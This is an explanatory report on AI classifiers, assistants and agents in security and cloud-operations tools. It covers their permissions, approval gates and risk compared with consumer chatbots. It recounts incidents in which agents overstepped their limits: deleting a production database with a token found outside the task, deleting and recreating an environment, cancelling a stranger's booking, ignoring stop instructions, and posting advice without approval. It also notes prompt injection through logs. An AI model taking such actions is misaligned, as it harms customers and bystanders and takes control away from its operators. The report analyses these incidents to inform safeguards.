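# AI components in security and infrastructure tools: their risks, permission boundaries and human approval

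## What are these AI components, and what can they reach?

An AI component is any part of a security or infrastructure tool whose output comes from a machine-learning model, whether the model scores web traffic or plans the repair of a failed service. These tools include firewalls, which decide which network traffic may pass, and endpoint protection, the successor to antivirus software, which monitors the programs on laptops and servers. They also include cloud consoles, which let engineers rent and configure machines in the data centres of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and operations platforms, which help staff notice and repair outages.

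These products need privilege, the right to read or change resources that ordinary users cannot. Antivirus software opens other programs' files and can stop those programs from running. An operations platform may read the records of hundreds of servers. A model built into either product gets some of that product's privilege, and the vendor and the customer between them decide how much.

Operators want AI in these tools mainly because of the volume of work. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes specialist teams and manual procedures under growing strain, and analysts who need help with the number of alerts. Attackers who use AI also get from a newly found flaw to a working attack sooner, which leaves defenders less time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of the field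 by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), observes that monitoring data, tickets and configuration files have grown faster over the past decade than the teams who maintain them. AI-written code adds to the work. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google keeps its services running, reports that organisations are aiming for up to a fourfold rise in developers' productivity, which would mean more software to operate.

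The components fall into three kinds, according to what happens to the model's output. A classifier produces a score or a label, which a rule turns into an action. An assistant produces text for a person to read and use. An agent chooses steps and carries them out through other software.

### Classifiers

A web firewall inspects each request before it reaches a website. Conventional rules compare the request with known attack patterns, and attackers get past them by slightly altering a known attack. The model in Cloudflare's *WAF attack score* is meant to catch the altered versions. It scores each request from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (probably clean). The score blocks nothing unless the customer writes a rule that acts on it. Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that blocks scores of 20 or less, since requests scoring 21 to 50 can come from legitimate visitors.

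Endpoint protection tests files in a similar way, in two stages. In Microsoft Defender Antivirus, small models on the device classify files within milliseconds, according to Microsoft. If a file is unfamiliar, the software sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's cloud. It can keep a suspicious file from running until larger models there return a result, within seconds, that allows or blocks it.

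Microsoft's Entra ID Protection assesses logins and assigns each a low, medium or high risk that someone has stolen the user's credentials. The customer's access policy then determines the response, such as requiring a second proof of identity or a password change.

Some classifiers trigger much more disruptive actions. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender products, combines signals from devices, email and user accounts to identify the devices and accounts an attacker controls. It then disconnects a laptop from the network or suspends an employee's account without waiting for human approval. Security staff can undo the action afterwards.

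### Assistants

Microsoft Security Copilot is an assistant inside the products used by a security operations centre, the team that monitors a larger organisation for attacks and responds to them. Analysts can ask it in ordinary language to summarise alerts or explain what a suspicious script does. It can also turn a request to search the logs into a query in KQL, the search language of Microsoft's security tools. It drafts security policies and checks them for conflicts with existing ones. Analysts still have to check the results. Microsoft warns that a query can look valid but cover a different period from the one requested.

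Copilot reads data with the permissions of whoever has signed in. An analyst without permission to see incidents in Sentinel, where Microsoft's customers collect their security logs, cannot see them through Copilot either. But according to Microsoft, a colleague who opens a link to a shared session sees the full answers, even without access to the data behind them.

Cloud administration tools also include AI assistants. Engineers use a cloud console to reach the control plane, the interfaces for configuring, creating and deleting infrastructure. The control plane is separate from the traffic that the infrastructure carries. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a chat in which staff can ask about the health of their resources or the progress of a deployment without opening several consoles.

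### Agents

That chat is part of a larger product, AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent). An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps through tools such as command shells and APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise defines agentic AI by its ability to plan, decide and act toward a goal. AWS Ops Agent starts an investigation as soon as an alert or a support ticket arrives. Microsoft sells a similar product, Azure SRE Agent. Both are used for incident response, which means finding out why a service has failed and restoring it.

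There is no sharp line between an assistant and an agent. Bilal and colleagues describe a series of levels, starting with a read-only assistant that gathers information. Systems at the next level suggest hypotheses and queries, and those above them draft configuration changes and test them. At the highest level, a controller keeps applying changes and verifying the results. They define each level by the tools that read, the tools that write, and the checks that the agent cannot bypass.

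A product can move up this ladder quickly. Earlier in 2026, AWS described its agent's tools as unable to change anything in a customer's systems, except to open tickets and support cases. The 25 August entry in AWS's *What's new* introduced "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only directed actions are on by default, but those that create or modify resources stay off until the customer enables them.

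### What access they hold

A principal is a human or machine identity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Security Copilot can use the principal of the person using it, while Azure SRE Agent has its own and can also borrow another. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent's own identity has no permissions until the customer assigns it some resource groups, which are bundles of related servers, databases and other resources. The customer also chooses a permission level. Reader, the default, lets the agent view resources and query logs and metrics. Privileged also lets it carry out approved changes directly, such as restarting a container (a packaged, running copy of a program) or adding capacity. To make a change, an agent at the Reader level can ask an administrator to lend it their permissions for that one operation.

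The name "Reader" is slightly inaccurate, because at both levels the agent also receives a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings. That role covers the whole subscription, which can contain many resource groups.

Lending rights for a single operation follows the rule of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task needs, and only while the task needs it. AWS's ready-made role for directed actions is much broader. Its policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows nearly every action on every resource in an account, except in the services that manage identities, credentials and organisations. AWS treats the role as an upper limit, and customers can substitute a narrower role.

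A permission's reach also determines its blast radius, meaning the systems and people that one wrong action can affect. For example, restarting one container interrupts one service, while suspending an administrator's account locks that person out of every system that relies on that account.

The products described so far can hold the following access, though in several cases only after the customer has switched it on.

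| Resource | Access that a component can hold |
|---|---|
| Log stores | Azure SRE Agent queries logs and metrics in its assigned resource groups. AWS Ops Agent also reads logs in outside monitoring services such as Datadog and Splunk. |
| Secrets | AWS Ops Agent stores the keys and tokens for the tools a customer connects. Since August 2026, AWS has also let customers give it permission to decrypt data. |
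| Firewall and network rules | Attack disruption blocks traffic to and from a suspicious device. AWS Ops Agent can add a network route once an operator approves. |
| Identity settings | Attack disruption suspends accounts in Microsoft's own directories and, in preview, takes action in the identity services of Okta and AWS. |
| Code and deployment | AWS Ops Agent reads code repositories and deployment pipelines, and its GitHub connection can include write access. Azure SRE Agent at the Privileged level restarts and scales running services. |

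### One alert, step by step

An operations agent works mostly from telemetry, the data a system records about itself. The three main forms of telemetry are logs, which are text records of single events; metrics, which are measurements over time, such as processor load; and traces, which follow one request through every service that handles it. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues divide an agent's run into activation, analysis and the submission of a solution.

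*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), a practitioner's trial from August 2026, shows the whole sequence. It uses a demonstration that breaks an application's connection through a NAT gateway, the device that servers on a private network use to reach the internet.

A run of this kind begins with an alert, though a ticket or a chat message can also start the agent. Monitoring software raises an alert when a rule fires, for instance on too many errors within a few minutes, or when a measurement departs from its normal pattern. At this stage the agent has only read its first input.

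Next it queries the telemetry over several rounds, choosing each query based on earlier results. AWS Ops Agent compares the telemetry with recent code changes and deployments, since either may have caused the fault. Any code the agent runs during an investigation stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment where calls to AWS can read resources but cannot modify or delete them. The agent records each step in a journal that it cannot later edit. It also posts findings to tools such as Slack, a workplace messaging service, or ServiceNow, a ticketing system, but it does not write to the failing system during this stage.

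The agent then gives a diagnosis and a plan for the repair. In Takayama's trial, the plan was to add a route to the network's configuration. AWS has the agent include ways to confirm that the repair worked and to reverse it if necessary. The plan is only text at this stage, and nothing in the network has been repaired yet.

The agent writes to the live system last. Takayama told the agent to execute the plan, the agent requested approval, and Takayama pressed the button to approve. AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. The agent used these credentials to call CreateRoute, a control plane function. The new route appeared in the console and the application recovered.

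An earlier attempt with a different fault had stopped at this point. Takayama had deleted a firewall rule so that an application lost contact with its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule. The broad ready-made role allowed that change, but AWS keeps a separate list of actions that the agent supports, and that list didn't include the function for adding such a rule, so the agent couldn't carry out its plan.

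Other vendors divide the sequence differently. The training exercise in Microsoft's *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* has seven stages (detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute, verify), which students apply to a product catalogue that suddenly returns server errors. Google divides the work among a read-only system that gathers context in about two minutes, an agent that picks the remedy and a separate gateway that carries it out. The person's role also varies. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish a mode in which the agent recommends a repair and an engineer makes it from a fully autonomous mode. Takayama's trial falls between the two, because the agent made the change after a person had approved it.

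Everything the agent reads becomes part of the model's input, and some of that text comes from people outside the organisation. For example, a web server's log can contain text that a visitor typed into an address bar. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in a model's input so that the model acts on it as an instruction or a trusted fact. AWS lists logs and resource tags, the labels that customers attach to their cloud resources, among its agent's ordinary inputs, and makes customers responsible for connecting only sources whose data they trust. AWS also advises customers to remove personal information before it goes into the logs, because the agent does not filter it out of its summaries.

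## How does their risk differ from that of a consumer chatbot?

A consumer chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a general assistant that the public uses for advice, writing and conversation. In its basic form, it returns text to one person, who decides what to do with it. A security or infrastructure component may run on the same model and make the same mistakes, but those mistakes can affect other systems and people.

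### The comparison, dimension by dimension

A basic chatbot can access the conversation and any files the user adds. If it suggests a wrong command, nothing happens until somebody runs it, and then it runs with that person's rights. The components described above may be able to access log stores, firewall rules and identity settings. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, puts privilege first among its five categories of risk. In the agencies' view, an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

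An error by an AI component in these tools can also affect many people at once. One wrong change to a shared firewall can cut off everyone behind it, while a chatbot's bad answer reaches one user at a time, and that user may not act on it. Over a year, the chatbot's errors may still affect more people in total.

Users can disregard a chatbot's text, but AI components in security and infrastructure tools can take actions that are permanent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents running on its Claude models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is only a rough guide to infrastructure. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering, and Claude itself classified each action in isolation, so the figure can miss a series of individually harmless steps that together do permanent damage. Even at 0.8%, an agent that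 takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. Reversible actions can also do lasting harm, since closing a firewall port that an agent opened does not recover the data that left in the meantime.

With a chatbot, a person reads the reply before anything happens. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the *International AI Safety Report*, says a chatbot has a human in the loop, while an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an agent's failure could cause harm before anyone can intervene. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and some of the rest may have had a reviewer Anthropic could not see.

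The two also differ in who writes the model's input. A chatbot's user writes most of it, although a chatbot that searches the web also reads pages written by strangers. An operations agent reads telemetry, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a channel an adversary can write to. Manipulated telemetry has led agents to compromise the systems they managed.

A bad answer from a consumer chatbot usually harms the person who chose to use it or someone close to them. An agent that runs a bank's servers can harm the bank's customers, who did not choose it and few of whom will know it exists.

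Finally, a chatbot can often refuse a request without doing much harm. Someone who is refused help with a letter can look elsewhere. But an attacker keeps working while a security component waits, and a failed service stays down while an operations agent waits. Developers therefore can't make these components safe just by making them more cautious. The same is sometimes true of chatbots, since a person in a mental-health crisis may come to harm without a useful reply.

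### Where consumer chatbots are worse

The most obvious disadvantage of consumer chatbots is the number of people exposed. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, and they need no training to do so. Even rare problems can therefore involve many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. That was roughly 490,000 people at the time, and the same share of a billion would be 700,000. The report finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause specific mental-health conditions, though they might amplify delusions in already vulnerable people.

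A chatbot's replies can also do harm. In one study that the report cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reliably refused to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide but differed on less clear-cut ones, such as the easiest way to buy a gun. When researchers tuned models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

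Over-reliance is harder to detect than a bad answer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines AI companions, chatbots designed for lasting social and emotional interaction. Months of turning to a companion for comfort can grow into dependence even if each reply is appropriate, so a filter that checks one reply at a time would miss it. Some studies link heavy use of companions to greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it.

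Privacy risks also differ. Security components read sensitive data too, but an employer's administrators decide what they may see. Consumers tell chatbots about their own plans and problems. OpenAI's advertising system uses the current ChatGPT conversation to choose which ads to show and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may also use their other ChatGPT activity. OpenAI says advertisers get no access to private conversations.

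A permission boundary is an enforced limit on what a component can do, regardless of what its model outputs. Such a boundary would prevent few of these harms, because a chatbot can, for example, encourage a delusion without any privileges.

### One piece of bad advice in three settings

Suppose someone upgrades MongoDB, a widely used database, from version 7.0.26 to 8.0.17, and an application then reports an error whenever it connects. A model recommends going back to 7.0.26. This is bad advice for two reasons, although it sounds reasonable because the error began with the upgrade.

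The first is that older database software often can't use files written by a newer version. MongoDB's *Downgrade 8.0 to 7.0* rules out this kind of downgrade for the free Community Edition and requires paying customers to go through MongoDB's support staff. Other databases have similar limits. According to MySQL, version 8.0.34 will not start on files created by 8.0.35. Most MySQL downgrades to an earlier release series also require that no one has used the newer version's features on the data.

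The second reason is that version 7.0.26 has a security flaw, MongoBleed, which lets an outsider read fragments of the server's memory without logging in. Coopersmith (2025), in *"MongoBleed" CVE-2025-14847 in many versions of MongoDB*, relays MongoDB's list of affected versions, which includes 7.0.26, and its advice to upgrade immediately. On 29 December 2025, the US cyber-security agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack, according to the security company Akamai.

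A hobbyist who gets bad advice about a server from a chatbot is probably the only person who can reject it, and may not know enough to do so. But the chatbot cannot access the server, and the hobbyist doesn't have to act right away. They can read the manual, back up the data first or leave the website broken for a week. At worst, they lose their own data and expose whatever passwords the server had in memory.

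Now suppose the database belongs to an online shop, and a read-only assistant gives the same advice to the engineer on call. The assistant has read the logs, so it can cite the exact error and the time of the upgrade, which makes the advice more persuasive. The engineer has permission to follow it and a reason to hurry, because customers are waiting. But the engineer may spot the mistake, a colleague may question the change, or a rehearsal on a copy of the database may fail. If none of these checks stops the change, the shop may go down until staff restore a backup, and it will lose any orders placed after that backup was made. On some cloud services, restoring a backup is the only way to undo an upgrade. Oracle's *Major Version Upgrade* says customers can't downgrade its managed MySQL databases and should make a backup before upgrading.

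An agent with write access can carry out the same advice itself. It can stop the database, install 7.0.26 and restart it, perhaps within minutes, without having to persuade anyone. Staff can stop it only if they are watching or have set limits beforehand, such as denying it permission to change versions or requiring an approval gate. At an approval gate, an action waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it.

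The old version may refuse to start on the newer files, which protects the data for the moment. But an agent told to clear errors might then clear this one by starting the database in an empty folder. The shop would be back online with no customer or order records. If several servers show the same error, the agent could repeat the repair on all of them before anyone reads the first alert. If the old version instead starts normally, the error disappears, the monitoring shows a healthy service, and the security flaw stays open until someone checks the version number.

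### Five components compared

A component can do harm through what it holds back or lets through, as well as through write access. A phishing classifier, which looks for fraudulent email, can delay an organisation's legitimate messages. For a week in February 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service held back some users' legitimate messages and delivered them later, according to a copy of the status notice, *EX1227432* (2026). Microsoft preliminarily attributed the problem to an updated rule for web links. A machine-learning model can cause similar problems. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that one marked Gmail messages as spam in May 2025.

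Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent decides whether alerts are real attacks or false alarms, and resolves them on its own. Microsoft requires customers to let the phishing version of the agent read emails and manage alerts. Microsoft lists password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, among the newer agent's alert types. If the agent dismisses an alert about a real attack of this kind, the attacker gains time even though the agent has changed nothing in the systems under attack.

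The risk in firewall and cloud changes depends largely on whether the component only drafts a change or also applies it. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 published systems that use language models for network and IT operations. Eight were read-only, and five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None demonstrated an independently assessed way to roll back a change, so there is little evidence yet that such agents can reliably reverse their own mistakes.

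Coding agents with deployment rights can release software to live systems. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated the risk of deploying bug fixes to live web applications at an average of 3.6 out of 10, the same as responding to fire emergencies. That average covers many small fixes, so it is a poor guide to the risk of the worst one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, but users with about 750 sessions of experience let it run on full automatic approval more than 40% of the time.

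The table below assumes a typical configuration of each component.

| Component | Access | What one error can affect | Can staff undo it? | Chance to intervene | Harm from failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing classifier | Reads and quarantines email | Email across an organisation | Yes, by releasing the messages late | Usually only afterwards | Fraudulent email reaches employees |
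| Firewall-rule assistant | Reads rules and drafts new ones | Everyone behind the firewall, once an engineer applies the draft | The rule, yes; leaked data, no | Before the engineer applies it | Low, since the engineer can write the rule |
| Alert-triage agent | Reads alerts and email, closes alerts | Systems that the dismissed alert concerned | The alert, yes; the attacker's extra time, no | Only if someone rechecks closed alerts | A real attack waits in the queue |
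| Cloud remediation agent | Restarts and reconfigures live services | All users of one or more services | A restart or setting, usually; deleted data, only from a backup | Very little without an approval gate | The outage continues |
| Coding agent with deployment rights | Changes code and releases it | All users of the application | The code, usually; altered data, only from a backup | Before release, if a test or reviewer can block it | Usually low, but high for an urgent security fix |

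### When a consumer assistant acts

Consumer assistants now also act through tools. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man called Andrew who ran a personal assistant on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools. He asked it to book gym classes, and it found that the booking system's API would accept reservations months earlier than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent told him that it had cancelled the first person's place, which moved him up to third.

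Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back on the waiting list, but it couldn't. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the API checked a user's rights before making a reservation or adding someone to a waiting list, but not before cancelling a reservation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with a notice on 11 August, which pointed out that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access.

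This story warrants caution. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and the technology magazine Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about his account. The Directorate's notice relies on the ABC's report, so it is not independent confirmation. Reports also disagree on the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after Andrew's request, which would mean he had asked for something that the gym offered no legitimate way to do. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts the cancellation before the request, which would mean the agent removed a stranger unprompted while testing what it could do.

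In either version, a consumer product harmed someone who had never chosen to use it, before anyone could intervene. Consumer products and infrastructure tools therefore differ only in degree on reversibility, the time available to intervene and who bears the harm. Blast radius also differs in degree, since the harm here affected one place in one queue, while an infrastructure agent's mistake can affect every customer of a company. The same is true of the source of the input, because consumer agents also read websites and emails written by strangers. A consumer agent with access to someone's bank account may be riskier on most of these dimensions than an operations assistant that can only read logs.

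An infrastructure agent's risk differs in kind from a consumer chatbot's because of the privileges the agent holds. Andrew's agent had an ordinary customer's rights and exceeded them through a flaw, so a proper authorisation check would have stopped it. An infrastructure agent that deletes the wrong database may be authorised to delete databases, in which case it would pass the same check. Preventing the deletion requires a narrower permission or a check on that particular action.

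The harm caused by failing to act is almost a difference in kind between the two. A consumer chatbot can usually hold back without doing much harm, and the main exception is when the user is in crisis. If Andrew's agent had stopped to ask, he would only have stayed fourth on the list. A component that guards a network has no such harmless default, so its operators have to decide beforehand whether, in doubtful cases, it should risk blocking a legitimate user or letting an attacker through.

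## What has gone wrong in production?

Production is the set of live systems that customers depend on. Engineers try out changes on a separate copy called staging. Since late 2025, AI agents and assistants have helped cause several production failures that involved no attacker. The best-known cases are from Amazon, PocketOS (a small software company) and Meta. Accounts of the damage or its cause conflict in all three cases.

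### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of AWS's two regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China. The failure drew wide attention only in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it.

The newspaper's account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, so Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer. AWS would normally require a second person to approve changes, but these engineers could make them without that approval.

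Amazon published a rebuttal in which it blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

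The two accounts largely overlap. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a duration. Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which closes the gap the newspaper's sources described. Those sources acknowledge that the damage was limited, and one senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

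That employee spoke of more than one outage because the Financial Times also reported a second, involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event took place elsewhere in Amazon. So there probably was a second incident, but outside the cloud business. Little else about it is public. Even for the first incident, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date and relies on press coverage, a blog post and Amazon's reply.

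A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, that reference was removed from the document before the meeting to discuss it.

In its public statement, Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems let one user's error spread further than it should have. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because weak limits may explain why the outage was so large, but the engineer's error came from following the AI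 tool's advice.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The PocketOS case is better documented because both the customer and its cloud provider published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts applications. The day after the incident, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

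On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging. It found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, where Railway stores a database's files. Railway's API requires a token, a string of characters that proves what the caller may do. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for everything in the account. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried it out immediately.

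The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

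Reports still conflict on whether PocketOS recovered its data. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also records significant data loss. Both accounts are consistent with what Crane knew on 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible.

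Two days later, on 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems.

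The later version is more credible because Crane had been publicly attacking Railway and had no reason to flatter it. PocketOS therefore probably lost no data permanently, but its customers went at least one working day without three months of records.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists three kinds, for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to a single environment such as staging. He admits that the choice was not obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But these restrictions only limit where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could only change domains. Of the options Abdelwahab describes, only the separate sign-in system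 for outside apps offers permissions that detailed.

Railway's main fix was to extend its soft delete, which keeps data for a set period after a deletion request so that the customer can cancel. People who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to cancel, but programs that used the API, including the agent, did not. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and delays the deletion of backups as well.

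The change would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, because Crane noticed the loss quickly and alerted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less with a system that nobody watches. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect the records inside a database, which an agent with the right password can erase without deleting the volume.

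### Meta and the unapproved reply

The Information, a technology news site that saw Meta's internal incident report, describes an incident at the company in March 2026. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent did so and then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The agent changed nothing in the affected systems.

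The answer was wrong, but the employee who had asked the question followed it, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data that they were not authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, which Information Age calls the company's highest rating, but The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* and other reports call it the second-highest.

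Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, quoted in Frank Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, stressed that the agent had only answered a question. A footer identified the agent as an automated bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

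Nobody outside Meta has explained what the advice was or which setting the employee changed. According to Privacy Guides, an employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe. The agent's wrong answer was therefore one of several causes, and outsiders cannot judge how much it contributed.

Two safeguards were missing. The agent could post in the forum without approval from the engineer who had requested the analysis, and nothing stopped a single employee from making a change that exposed sensitive data. The engineer might have caught the agent's mistake, but the post went directly to someone who needed an answer and had the power to act on it.

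### A developer's 48,000 files

A later case, from September 2026, comes from a developer's first-hand report on Reddit, which has since disappeared from the site. The damage was much smaller, affecting files on one person's computer and no customers. The case is still useful because the developer had given the agent explicit limits.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer asked Claude Code to repair programs that analyse stock-options data, working only on copies. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the original files.

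The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script protected the junctions but not the folders nested beneath them. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, about 7,300 from the old mirror and 48,218 originals. It also destroyed the project's history in Git, which records earlier versions of code. The developer kept no copy elsewhere and admitted to not using version control properly.

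The agent included a safeguard for linked folders, apparently to follow its instructions, but the safeguard had a gap. The agent at PocketOS also misjudged what a command would affect. When asked to explain afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the rest of the record, because the agent was working in staging at the time.

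In both cases, the command that deleted the data could also delete the primary backups. PocketOS recovered because Railway had other copies that the command could not reach.

### The causes compared

The table follows the Financial Times' sources on what Kiro did and Amazon on the retail outage.

| Case | Access held | Step that caused the harm | Missing safeguard | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
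| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent had an engineer's permissions, which were too broad | Agent deleted and recreated an environment | Narrower role; second approver | One service in one region down for 13 hours | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Engineer could change the shop's systems | Engineer followed an AI tool's wrong advice | Up-to-date source; limit on how far one error spreads | One of several outages | Updated internal guidance |
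| Meta, March 2026 | Agent could post on a forum; employee could change access to data | Employee followed an agent's wrong advice | Approval before posting; check on the access change | Data open to unauthorised staff for almost two hours | Access closed; no further details public |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token valid for the whole hosting account | Agent deleted a production volume | Narrower token; delay or confirmation before deletion | At least a day without three months of records | Data recovered; 48-hour soft delete |
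| Developer's files, September 2026 | Agent could write to the original files | Agent's script deleted files through links | Write protection for the originals; remote backup | 48,218 files lost | None reported |

### Was it access control or the AI?

Amazon blames the Cost Explorer outage on access control rather than AI, and much supports that explanation. A narrower role would have stopped Kiro from causing the outage, whatever it tried to do. Similarly, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and write protection would have protected the developer's files. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, who calls the PocketOS deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". His company sells access-control software, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

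Broad permissions made the deletions possible, but they do not explain why anything used those permissions to delete a live system. Crane's token could delete the volume from the day he created it. A conventional script for managing domains could have used the token for years without doing so, because nobody would have written that step, whereas the agent chose it itself. Abdelwahab admits the faults in Railway's API, which Railway had every reason to play down, and also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. An ordinary tool deletes an environment when a person tells it to, but according to the Financial Times, the engineers let Kiro make changes and Kiro chose deletion. Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool" leaves out this difference.

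People also make bad choices, and Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but testing it would require counting the changes made with and without AI, and how many went wrong in each group.

The agent at PocketOS acted destructively even though Crane's project rules and Cursor's own prompt told it not to do so unasked. However, the rule it later quoted concerned Git commands and did not mention databases. Landymore reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said an OpenClaw agent had nearly emptied her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. In an experiment at Northeastern University, reported by Information Age, a researcher asked an agent to delete one confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset the whole email program.

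The two explanations are compatible, because the deletion at PocketOS needed both a token that allowed it and an agent that attempted it. A permissions fix is easier to verify, since an engineer can test definitively whether a token can delete a volume but cannot test every situation in which a model might try deletion as a repair. That is a good reason to start with permissions, even for someone who thinks the agent's judgement was the worse failure.

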